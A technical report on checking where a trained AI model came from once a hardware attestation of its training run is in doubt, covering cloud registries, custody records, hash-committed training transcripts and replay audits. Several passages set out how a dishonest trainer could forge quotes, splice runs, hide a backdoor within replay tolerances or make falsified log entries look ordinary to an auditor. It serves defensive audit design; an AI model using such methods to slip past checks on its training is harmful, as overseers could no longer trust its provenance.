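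The design then ties the TPM to the enclave. During startup, the server records hashes of its firmware and hypervisor in the TPM. A virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only if those hashes have the expected values. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own quote. The verifier checks Intel's chain and the provider's chain, confirms the key's hash matches, and compares the startup measurements in both sets of evidence. A training program could include the key's hash in the list it already compresses into its report data.

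Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on bare-metal TDX servers in Google's cloud. They proved that an attacker who controls all the host's software can't make a machine elsewhere pass as one in the data centre, as long as the provider doesn't tamper with the hardware and nobody forges the processor's signatures. They also exclude attacks on hardware vulnerabilities unknown at deployment, which are a major concern for someone rereading an attestation years later. Location evidence makes physical attacks unlikely, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the processor.

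They consider bare metal the stronger setting because outsiders can check everything down to the hypervisor. In a managed service, the provider controls the virtual TPM and issues the certificates, so the result depends on the provider's integrity. That ranking suits a reader who distrusts whoever runs the host. The hospital mainly distrusts the company, so it may prefer a managed service in which the company never controlled the hypervisor. The design doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable registers for recording software that loads after launch.

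The assumption about signatures doesn't rule out forgery. A company that had stolen the key from its own server could apparently rent a cloud machine, obtain genuine TPM evidence there, and copy the matching hash into a forged TDX quote. To catch this, the verifier has to check which processor platform the quote came from.

According to Flashbots, where several of the designers of DCEA work, Google has a public registry for checking whether a TDX machine is Google's by looking up the platform identifier in its certificate. The forger in this scenario would fail the check, because Intel signed the stolen key's certificate, which contains the identifier of the company's own server. Unlike the TPM evidence, which someone has to collect during the run, this check may also work on an old quote if the reader has the certificate.

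Rezabek and colleagues describe the identifier as resettable, and servers eventually leave the fleet. If the registry lists only current machines, a genuine quote from 2025 could fail the lookup in 2030. The company should therefore save the registry's response on the day of the run and timestamp it along with the quote. A retired server can also allow a forged quote to pass. If the provider sells the server without clearing its keys, the buyer could extract one and sign quotes that appear to come from Google. A reader who asks for a log entry from 2025 would expose any backdated quotes.

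In Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, the provider signs a token stating that a particular machine is in its inventory, and the verifier matches the token to an identifier in the quote (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). This is simpler than DCEA but doesn't show whether the hypervisor was sound. Both schemes give a snapshot that relies on the provider's records. If a corrupt operator carried an endorsed machine out of the building, it would keep producing valid proofs until the token expired or the provider corrected its inventory.

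Some readers may accept the cloud provider's own check of the evidence. Microsoft's Azure cloud checks the evidence itself and issues a signed result. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this a "proprietary black box" because outsiders have to trust Microsoft's signature. A hospital that already trusts the provider to guard the server gives up little by also trusting its signature, although the signature depends on one more key that could leak.

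### Custody records for a company's own server

A company that trains on its own server has no neutral host, but it can let someone else monitor the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that a certifying party could vouch for the site and for untampered hardware, with intrusion detection to reveal physical access. Its example is Apple, which controls its servers from manufacture to operation, though Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders can't verify the result independently. For servers on a company's premises, Rezabek and colleagues propose combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records, under a trusted certifier.

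These records have to be continuous, because the device used in DDRop takes only one short visit to install. They also have to come from someone other than the company.

Even a perfect record covers only the time after it began. Suppose the company extracted the server's machine key and reassembled the server before the custodian sealed the room. The custodian's log would show nothing wrong, yet the company could forge a quote on a laptop the day the run was due to end. To prevent this, the custodian would have to supervise a factory reset before sealing the room. If nobody thought to do this at the time, the record still makes DDRop unlikely but is much weaker evidence against a stolen key.

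### A second vendor's attestation

If Intel's signature has become doubtful, a signature from another vendor may still be good, but it helps only if that vendor's report supports the same claim. NVIDIA's report in the example doesn't, because it contains nothing about the dataset or the weights.

It would be more useful for an AMD machine to follow the run on Intel hardware, recompute a random sample of the steps as they happened, and sign the hash of the final weights. A cheat would then have to forge two quotes. If half of cheats could forge each one, and the two abilities were unrelated, a quarter could forge both. With the same 5% starting point, the chance of cheating would fall from 2.6% with one quote to 1.3% with two.

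If the company owns both machines, its ability to forge the Intel quote is probably related to its ability to forge the AMD one, because both companies' processors share the weakness that DDRop exploits. Someone with the equipment and skill to attack one server would find the other easier to attack. If everyone who could forge the Intel quote could also forge the AMD one, the chance of cheating would stay at 2.6%. The second attestation is most useful if the two machines belong to different hosts, because a cheat would then need access to both.

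## What must be saved during training so that the run can be checked without the enclave?

A custody log, a cloud registry and a second vendor's attestation each require the hospital to trust another party. If the hospital's auditor could recompute part of the training run on an ordinary machine, the result wouldn't depend on any processor's signature. The December 2025 quote fixes the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the final weights, but contains nothing about the 20,000 steps in between. The auditor can therefore recompute those steps only if the company saved the right files during the run, which together make up a training transcript.

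### Shavit's proposal for inspecting large runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first full proposal for overseeing large training runs with such records, so that governments could check whether companies or other governments followed agreed rules. Firmware on each AI chip would interrupt it at random moments and log a hash of the model weights in its memory. The company would store a transcript of each run, containing the settings, the random seed, the training batches in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state saved at intervals. An inspector who found a logged hash could demand the matching transcript, rerun a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints, and check whether the results were close to the saved ones.

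Shavit took the idea of rerunning stretches of training from proof of learning, a 2021 scheme for showing who had trained a model. Catching a forbidden run is harder, because the company knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a fake transcript than it spent on training. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

The chip logging in this proposal depends on the hardware, as a quote does, but the transcript does not. The example company could therefore keep a transcript without special firmware, as long as it has some other way to show when it fixed the contents.

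### A state from which training can restart

To recompute step 5,001, an auditor needs everything the program had in memory after step 5,000, not just the weights. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-disease classifier trained in time-limited sessions, lists what its program saved so that resuming an interrupted session wouldn't change the experiment. The list includes the model, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the loss scaler (a factor that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero), the state of the random-number generators, the position in the data, the step number and a fingerprint of the configuration.

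Even a single missing number can matter. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: m for the gradient and v for its square. It also counts the steps, t, to correct for both averages having started at zero. Each update is proportional to:

[m / (1 − β₁^t)] / √[v / (1 − β₂^t)]

With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's two bias corrections have almost no effect after 10,000 steps. If a program restores m and v but restarts the step count at 1, it will report no error, but the first update will be about 32% of the right size and the tenth about 15%. After 1,000 steps, the updates will still be about 20% too small.

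*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of a lost step count, in which one setup for the model GLM-5.3-Flash didn't restore the optimizer's count after a restart. The paper's system, which Amazon uses to check training software, found the fault. The loss after the restart differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The paper reports five faults, across three training frameworks and five models, in which a resumed run started from a state other than the saved one without raising an error.

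An honest company could easily file a transcript with such a gap. An auditor who replayed it would get different weights and might suspect fraud. The company can fix a gap in November 2025 but not in 2028, so it should test the transcript during the run by restoring a checkpoint, training up to the next one and comparing the two states. Comparing loss curves isn't enough because similar curves don't prove that the states are identical, as *ZOCheck* (2026) points out. *ZOCheck* instead hashed all the weights after each step.

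### What else a replay needs

The order of the training examples needs its own record, because the dataset hash in PAL\*M doesn't include it. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) proves that a run resumed from its complete state takes the same path as an uninterrupted one, apart from differences caused by the random order in which it samples the data.

The company can save the order of the training data as a list, or as a seed and the code that generates the order from it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Shavit and two colleagues use a stricter rule that derives the seed from a hash of the dataset, so the trainer can't pick a convenient order.

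A log of the order in which training data was used takes little space. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded 32 bytes for each small batch, including the batch's random seed, learning rate and step number, and kept the identifiers of the examples in a separate list. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the list together took 4.1 MB, while one checkpoint took 11.1 GB. Replaying the run on the same type of GPU with the same software reproduced every weight exactly. Abdullah X tested only single-GPU runs, and notes that the method generally can't rebuild such a record if the trainer didn't keep one.

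Even with the right order, a different machine may produce slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at once, and the order of the additions depends on its hardware and software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces several ways in which this and related differences break an exact replay.

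| Item to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Order of the examples | The auditor trains on different batches; many data loaders also change the order when the number of GPUs changes |
| Random-number method | One seed gives different numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU |
| Library versions and kernels (the programs that run on the GPU) | Another version may add in a different order, or round once where the original rounded twice |
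| GPU model | The same code may compile to different instructions |
| Parallel layout (how many GPUs, and how they divide the work) | The GPUs combine their gradients in a different order |

The simplest way to record most of this is to save the whole software image and write down the hardware. But an auditor may not have the same number of GPUs. *Zephon* (2026), a data-loading system, handles this by merging every GPU's data position into one checkpoint, from which any number of GPUs can resume.

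Donaghy and colleagues went further and removed the dependence on hardware. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using operations that always add in a fixed order, so anyone can replay a step on a single consumer GPU and get exactly the same bits. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimized software. A company has to accept that slowdown before the run starts, and most companies probably won't. The example company would more likely record its hardware and accept small differences, which leaves the auditor to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

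### Fixing the record with hashes

The company could edit its files before an auditor sees them. To rule this out, it can publish a commitment, which is a hash that doesn't reveal the files but won't match them if they are later changed. It can publish a hash of each file, or use either of two structures to combine many hashes into one.

Suppose a run has four checkpoints with hashes a, b, c and d. A hash chain adds them one at a time:

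k₁ = a, k₂ = H(k₁, b), k₃ = H(k₂, c), k₄ = H(k₃, d)

Changing the second checkpoint changes b, and therefore k₂, k₃ and k₄. A chain suits a run in progress because each new link also commits to everything before it.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs:

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

To show that the third checkpoint belongs to this root, the company hands over the checkpoint, d and H(a, b). The auditor computes c from the file, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root. With 200 checkpoints, the company supplies at most eight hashes, and with 2.5 million training records at most 22. An auditor can therefore check one record without seeing the others. Before Shavit's proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) put the settings, the batch indices and the hashes of the data into such a tree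 with a signed root.

The structure must also link the checkpoints into one run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) commits a Merkle root for each pass through the data and later reruns random segments. It acknowledges that its protocol doesn't require the segments to form a continuous run, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The remedy is to check that each segment starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the submitted model. The company can make this easy by using the same checkpoint as the end of one segment and the start of the next.

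*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds this continuity into every update. Each entry in its signed chain covers the weights and optimizer state before and after the step, and the data used. To save time, it hashes a compressed projection of the weights instead of the full weights, which slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by a factor of at most 1.19. This fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and that the trainer supposedly can't alter. Anyone who no longer trusts an enclave on that machine has little reason to trust such a program more.

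### Where to lodge the root

Someone other than the company has to hold the root, because a company with the only copy can edit the files and compute a new root. Abdullah X makes the same point about the hashes in the deletion system, which don't bind a malicious operator who controls both the files and the recorded hashes.

If the root is among the hashes in the quote, the quote shows that the transcript existed when the hardware signed, but only while the quote is sound. Once people can forge such quotes, the company could have written both the quote and the transcript in 2028. The reader then no longer knows when the company fixed the record, although an auditor can still restore a checkpoint and recompute the next 100 steps.

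The date of the training records matters even if the replayed steps match. Researchers have found ways to construct false records that pass some replay tests, and a forger with three years can try many of them. If the root hash of the records was lodged with a third party in 2025, the forger can only use records that existed by then.

Shavit suggested that each chip could send its hash to a server the inspector trusts and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The example company could use a timestamping authority or a public log, under the rules for dating signatures described earlier. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) describes a general design for such a log. A "transparency service" checks a signed statement against its policy and then records it on a ledger, a process the document compares to notarization.

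Lodging roots throughout the run is better than lodging one at the end. At the start, the company would commit to the dataset, the code, the settings and the base model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes a similar set of hashes for each run, and a later cryptographic proof could refer to them. The company would then lodge a new root every 1,000 steps, or 20 in all. A forger who works backwards from a finished model can't do this, because the early roots have to be public before the final weights exist.

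A forger could secretly finish the real run in October, prepare a false transcript, and publish its roots at a plausible pace in November. To rule this out, the company could publish the dataset's root first, then seed the data order with a public random number generated afterwards, so nobody could have computed the steps in that order before the number existed.

### A fixed record can still be false

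A lodged root proves that the transcript hasn't changed since the root was lodged but, like a log entry for a quote, it doesn't prove that the contents were true. A company could train on pirated books, list a licensed dataset in the transcript and commit to that list, and the hashes would still match. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction for logs of reinforcement-learning agents. Replaying the recorded actions verifies the record but "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

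Saved checkpoints let an auditor detect some lies. If the company trained on pirated books but claimed to have used only licensed ones, an auditor who starts from one checkpoint and trains on the licensed batches should get different weights from those in the next checkpoint. The auditor could not do this with a transcript that contained only hashes. Like the attestation, this check would not reveal a missing licence or an undisclosed run.

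### How much storage the example run needs

The example model has 7 billion parameters. A common training setup stores 14 bytes for each: 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two averages. One full state is therefore 98 GB. Saving it every 100 steps produces 200 checkpoints totaling 19.6 TB, which would fit on one large hard disk. The random-number states, the schedule and the data positions add very little.

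If the company saves checkpoints less often, it needs less storage but an auditor has to do more work to check any one part of the run:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Replay needed to check one disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 196 TB | 10 steps (0.05% of the run) |
| 100 | 200 | 19.6 TB | 100 steps (0.5%) |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 TB | 1,000 steps (5%) |
| 20,000 | 1 (the final state) | 0.1 TB | 20,000 steps (the whole run) |

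A full replay takes 20,000 steps however many checkpoints are saved. With 200 checkpoints, 200 machines could each replay one segment at the same time, but with only the final state, all the steps have to run one after another. Longer segments also let larger rounding differences build up, so the auditor has to tolerate a larger mismatch, which leaves more room for cheating. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps seems sensible for this run, since the disk space costs very little compared with the training.

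The company could also hash the state after every step while saving the full state only every 100 steps. When Donaghy and colleagues did this, hashing took about six seconds per step, which would add about 33 hours to a run of 20,000 steps. Hashing a model four times as large would presumably take longer. The hashes let an auditor find the exact step at which a replay departs from the record. They are much less useful if the replay isn't exact to the last bit, because even a harmless rounding difference changes the hash completely.

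Nguyen and colleagues save space in another way. After each pass through the data, the trainer submits the root, the verifier randomly selects some segments, and the trainer deletes the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests on small models. The method works well if the verifier is sure to be satisfied with that selection. It is a poor choice for an attestation that may come into doubt years later, because a new auditor could check only the segments that were kept.

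### Who keeps the files, and for how long

The company must keep the checkpoints, dataset, base model, code and software image for as long as anyone relies on the model, which for the hospital may be ten years. Unless the training run used operations like those in OPEN-1B, somebody must also keep a few GPUs of the right type in working order.

The company is the obvious party to keep the data and weights, since they are its secrets, but if it cheated it has a strong motive to get rid of them. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. That rule is harder to apply after eight years, when an honest company may have gone bankrupt or had a disk fail. The hospital's contract could require a second, encrypted copy with an escrow agent, and state what happens if neither copy is readable.

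An auditor can check the files without taking them away. In Shavit's design, the company first hands over only hashes. It later brings the files to a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed.

The hashes can leak information. If a training record is short and predictable, such as a patient's name with a diagnosis, anyone who sees its hash can test guesses until one matches. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep the number with the record.

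### When data has to be deleted

Some training records may have to be deleted, because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and a dataset's licence may run out. An auditor can't recompute a step that used a deleted record, and so can't check the segment containing that step. The other records can still be verified against the Merkle tree, because the deleted record's hash can stay in place.

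A few scattered deletions can make much of the run impossible to replay. Suppose each step in the example run uses 128 records and the run uses each record once, for a total of 2.56 million. Deleting one record prevents replay of one of the 200 segments. On average, 256 random deletions would leave about 55 segments intact, and 1,000 would leave only one or two. Before deleting anything, the company could ask an auditor to replay the affected segments and sign the results. Later readers would have to trust the auditor for those segments, but that is better than having no evidence for them.

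To remove the influence of deleted records, Abdullah X's system goes back to a checkpoint from before they first appeared and replays the run from there with those records given zero weight. The result exactly matches a separate run treated the same way, but it is a new model, so it can't confirm where the hospital's model came from. Abdullah X also warns that a list of identifiers may itself be sensitive after the records are gone, and that copies can survive in backups and old checkpoints. If the company added random numbers before hashing, it should delete those too, because otherwise someone could still use the remaining hashes to confirm a guess about a deleted record.

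### When the key was only in the enclave

A company that uses an enclave for secrecy may encrypt its checkpoints with a key that never leaves the enclave. If the training program created the key in the virtual machine's memory, the key was lost when the machine shut down. An SGX enclave can encrypt stored data with a key derived from the processor's secrets, but nobody can derive that key again once the processor has been scrapped. In either case, the public log will still contain the transcript's root, but nobody will be able to decrypt the transcript.

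Some companies keep the key on a separate server that releases it only to an enclave with a valid attestation. This is safer, but if the server requires the status "UpToDate", it will refuse the original machine after the next TCB recovery that affects it. An administrator then has to change the server's policy, so the company needs administrators who still have access years later.

The flaw may instead have exposed the key, in which case anyone who has it can read the files they copied. Re-encrypting the files under a new key won't undo that, but it should prevent them from reading files they copy later. The company's commitments will still hold after re-encryption if it hashed the files before first encrypting them. If it hashed only the encrypted versions, it must also keep those and the old key.

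The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the key outside the enclave, for instance by splitting it so that the company and an escrow agent must act together to recover it. If a publisher encrypted its data for the enclave alone, the company may never have had a readable copy, so the publisher has to agree to keep the original. The company should also decrypt one checkpoint on an ordinary machine before it shuts the enclave down, while it can still make another copy.

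## Can replaying an old run replace its attestation?

An auditor with a readable copy of the transcript can recompute the training run on an ordinary machine and compare the result with the company's record. If the two match, the auditor has evidence, independent of any chip's signature, that the model came from the listed program, dataset and settings. Unlike voiding the attestation and training again, replay tests the model that the hospital already uses, because the auditor follows the recorded run step by step.

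An auditor can feasibly replay every step of a run as small as the example. If the result matches the original bit for bit, the replay is better evidence of where the model came from than the December 2025 quote. The evidence is weaker if the auditor replays only part of the run or has to tolerate small differences, and no replay can support everything people want from an attestation.

### Replaying every step

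The auditor first checks the files against the root hash the company lodged in 2025. The auditor then loads the base model, trains it for 100 steps on the recorded batches, and compares the resulting weights and optimizer state with the first checkpoint. The auditor trains for another 100 steps from that checkpoint, compares again, and repeats this for all 200 segments. The last segment has to end at the weights the hospital uses. If every segment matches and begins where the previous one ended, the final weights are the result of training the base model on the recorded data.

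A full replay would also reveal whether an attacker had hijacked the training program partway through the run and changed the weights. The replay wouldn't match the original run, even though the quote would look normal.

Somebody still has to read the training program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. An auditor who reran that code would get a perfect match, so the auditor should build the program from source code that someone has reviewed, as with an attestation.

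Replaying the example run takes a modest amount of computation. Suppose each of its 2.56 million records is 1,000 tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. At the efficiency that Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary training software, that would take roughly 75 hours on one H100, or about nine hours on a server with eight. The auditor may well spend longer getting the old software to work than replaying the run.

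Training a large model from scratch takes far more computation. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps on their own hardware until together they have covered the whole run. This works because the data and checkpoints are public. A company with confidential data would have to pay for the whole replay or have only a sample of the steps checked.

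### Replaying a random sample

An auditor can check any one segment in this way without replaying the others. Call a segment bad if an honest replay wouldn't arrive at its recorded end. Suppose k of the N segments are bad and the auditor picks s of them at random. There are C(N, s) possible selections, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N, and C(N − k, s) of them contain no bad segment. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

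P(caught) = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Suppose the auditor replays 45 of the example's 200 segments, chosen at random. If only one segment is bad, the auditor has a 45/200, or 22.5%, chance of picking it. If ten are bad, the chance of missing the first is 155/200, the chance of then missing the second is 154/199, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.073, so the auditor has about a 93% chance of catching the company.

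| Segments replayed | 1 bad segment | 5 bad segments | 10 bad segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5% of the run) | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 45 (22.5%) | 22.5% | 72% | 93% |
| 100 (50%) | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 190 (95%) | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a company that trained on pirated books throughout and listed licensed ones, because nearly every segment would be bad and one or two checks would be enough. But a company could leave only one bad segment by splicing two runs together. Its record would follow the licensed run to step 10,000, jump to the weights of a model trained on pirated books, and continue honestly from there. The segments after the jump could still pass because, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a corrupted state doesn't make the later steps wrong, since the program may compute them correctly from that state.

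Such a jump would probably be large, and an auditor with all the checkpoints can measure the distance between consecutive ones without replaying anything. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), earlier work had shown that starting the replay with the few largest updates exposes records joined together in this way. To hide the jump, the company would have to spread it over many segments, which would make random checks more likely to find one of them. The auditor should therefore replay both the largest updates and a random selection of segments.

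A small edit is harder to find. A backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on a particular trigger, may not need a large change to the weights. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in SciCheck. In their tests, a scientist who tampered with one segment would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught.

The earlier calculation for forgeable quotes also shows how much a clean sample is worth. Suppose the hospital has discarded the quote and again puts the chance that the company cheated at 5%. If 45 segments match, that chance falls to about 0.4% if cheating would have left ten bad segments, but only to 3.9% if it would have left one, so a hospital that worries about backdoors should pay for the full replay.

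### Drawing the sample after the record is sealed

The formula holds only if the company can't predict the selection, as with the gradient checks that Ge and colleagues proposed. The auditor must therefore have the root hash of the whole record before making the selection.

Nguyen and colleagues point out a weakness in how SciCheck draws segments to check after each pass through the data. If the total number of checks is fixed and the scientist sees each one as it is drawn, the scientist can fake the rest of the run without risk after the last check. They suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability instead, so that the scientist can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. With a probability of 22.5% per segment, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad segments would be about 92%, almost the same as before.

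The source of the randomness matters too. If the auditor computed the selection from the root hash alone, the company could keep making harmless changes to its record until the selection missed the bad segment. With one bad segment and 45 checks, most attempts would succeed. Xia and colleagues' design combines the root hash with a number that a public service publishes after the auditor has acknowledged the sealed record. Their prototype uses the auditor's own random numbers, which is enough if the reader trusts the auditor.

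An old run has an advantage here. The example company lodged its root in 2025, so an auditor who draws segments in 2028 can be sure that the company didn't know during training which ones would be drawn.

Xia and colleagues' design rejects the run if the company sees an awkward selection and then claims that a disk failed. A second copy held by an escrow agent would protect an honest company from rejection after a real disk failure.

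### Choosing where to look

Training programs normally log the loss, a measure of the model's error, and the size of each update. Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use these logs to find suspicious steps with fewer checks. Their system, ReplayAudit, ranks the steps by how unusual their logged values are. It then makes about 80% of its checks among the most unusual 15% of steps and the rest among the remaining steps.

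In one test, they trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted two false log entries and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random under this rule. The first seven passed. The eighth had a logged update size of zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run.

They also measured audit time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, setting the number of checks so that each method had at least a 90% chance of directly selecting a bad step:

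| Type of cheating | Checks with uniform sampling | Checks guided by the logs | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at five steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at ten steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five updates skipped | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates looked unusual in the logs, so the guided method wasted most of its checks. Xia and colleagues set these numbers using their knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The company writes the logs and may know the ranking rule in advance, so it can make its bad steps look ordinary. For an old run, it seems safer to sample steps uniformly by default and also use the distances between checkpoints, which the auditor can measure directly.

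Logs are even less useful as a substitute for replay. Nguyen and colleagues tested three statistical detectors on runs in which the scientist stopped training early and filled in the record with slightly altered statistics from genuine steps. The detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Replaying ten segments worked much better. It caught every run in which half the steps were fabricated and almost every run in which 30% were, but between 31% and 49% of the runs with 10% fabricated passed. These results are close to what the formula predicts. However, the largest model had only about 500,000 parameters, and the forger did not try to build a record that would pass replay. Checking a run with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trains a reference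 model to calibrate the checks.

### Replaying inside a newer enclave

A company may refuse to let an auditor see its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which checks the training inside an enclave and reports only the result. The training runs on ordinary GPUs. Because a processor's enclave usually can't hold a whole large model, AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the provider saves the values that pass between neighbouring blocks and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks blocks at random, and the enclave recomputes them.

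Recording added 11% to 36% to the training time of two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the enclave took 48 seconds to check a block of four layers and eight steps. The records took up 146 GB for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the example run would need about 180 TB for records, compared with 19.6 TB for its 200 checkpoints.

The client can choose which blocks to check based on the kind of cheating it suspects. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the training data was poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks would have only a 36% chance of revealing it. Checking 10% of the blocks that take in the training data would have a 98% chance, because the substitution shows up in those blocks.

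AFTUNE's verdict is itself an attestation, and Jin and colleagues say that a compromised enclave would undermine it. But the client can have the check repeated, which isn't possible with the quote from the original run. If someone breaks the enclave that checked the blocks in 2026, a patched machine or another vendor's processor can recompute the same blocks in 2028, since the records and their hashes still exist.

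AFTUNE runs the check on the provider's side, so a neutral host is as important for the check as for the original quote. The example company trained inside a confidential virtual machine with confidential GPUs, so it could let an auditor replay whole segments in a newer machine of the same kind, without dividing them into layers as AFTUNE does.

### When an honest replay doesn't match

A mismatch shows cheating only if an honest replay would have matched. Donaghy and colleagues call training deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives that result on different hardware. Training libraries usually offer a setting for determinism but not for reproducibility.

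Replay works well with the same type of GPU, the same software and deterministic settings. Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The deterministic settings caused almost all of the extra training time, which was 13% to 50% on the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained only adapters, whereas the example run updates every weight.

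Different GPUs can give different results even for a short sum. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two lists of four numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs. An A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, but an L40S returned 0.

Accepting a replay that only comes close to the recorded run can let a forged record pass. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the scheme from which Shavit took the idea of replay, accepts replays within a set tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* describe false records whose errors stay within that tolerance, even though nobody trained the model in the way recorded.

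Choosing the limit is part of the problem. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* reports that honest replays differ more early in training than late, so a limit loose enough for the first steps is too loose for the last ones. It suggests tightening the limit as training proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues used honest replays to set their limit, which they expressed as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. For one type of network, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a replay could end 84% of that distance away from the recorded weights and still pass.

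Tolerances are not always that loose. Jin and colleagues tried to hide harmful changes to a model's weights within AFTUNE's limit and found that the changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences. The protection was weaker for the outputs of a trained model at 16-bit precision, where harmful changes could be as small as the rounding differences. The training results are encouraging, but a forger with several years to work might still find a harmful change that fits within the limit, which requiring an exact match would prevent.

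### Making the arithmetic match

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to reproduce a training run exactly on a different type of GPU. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits after each operation. Rounding usually removes the small differences between GPUs. But if a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction in close cases, and the auditor copies it. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

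In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay in the extra digits. They also put the log for a GPT-2 model at 18 MB per step, which would come to 360 GB over 20,000 steps. Their solution is to make every GPU add numbers in the same order. The version they tested worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, but OPEN-1B uses a later version that works across a cluster.

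Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't guarantee matching results if the chips round differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding within the sums. The training uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that an ordinary 32-bit sum is often exact, and an exact sum is the same in any order. The software uses little compute to check whether a given sum is exact, and switches to a slower exact method when it can't confirm this. Over 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical training states.

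| Approach | What the company must do during the run | Hardware on which replays have matched | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic settings | Switch them on and record the software | The same GPU type | 13–50% for a 7B model |
| Rounding log | Calculate at higher precision and save the log | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 20–40% for GPT-2 |
| Fixed order of addition, 32-bit | Use special operations on one GPU | Different NVIDIA GPUs | 67% and 126% for two Llama models |
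| Fixed order of addition, OPEN-1B | Use special operations throughout the cluster | CPUs, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | About 5 times as long in total |
| Exact sums | Train with 4-bit numbers | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–77% for 8B–14B models |

The company has to choose one of these before training starts. If the example run used ordinary 16-bit operations on H100s without deterministic settings, the company cannot guarantee an exact replay in 2028, even on another H100.

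### Settling a dispute over a replay

If an auditor gets different weights, the company may say the auditor made the mistake. Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure for such disputes, in which the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints to narrow the disagreement to a single interval. A judge can then recompute only that interval. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to a single operation.

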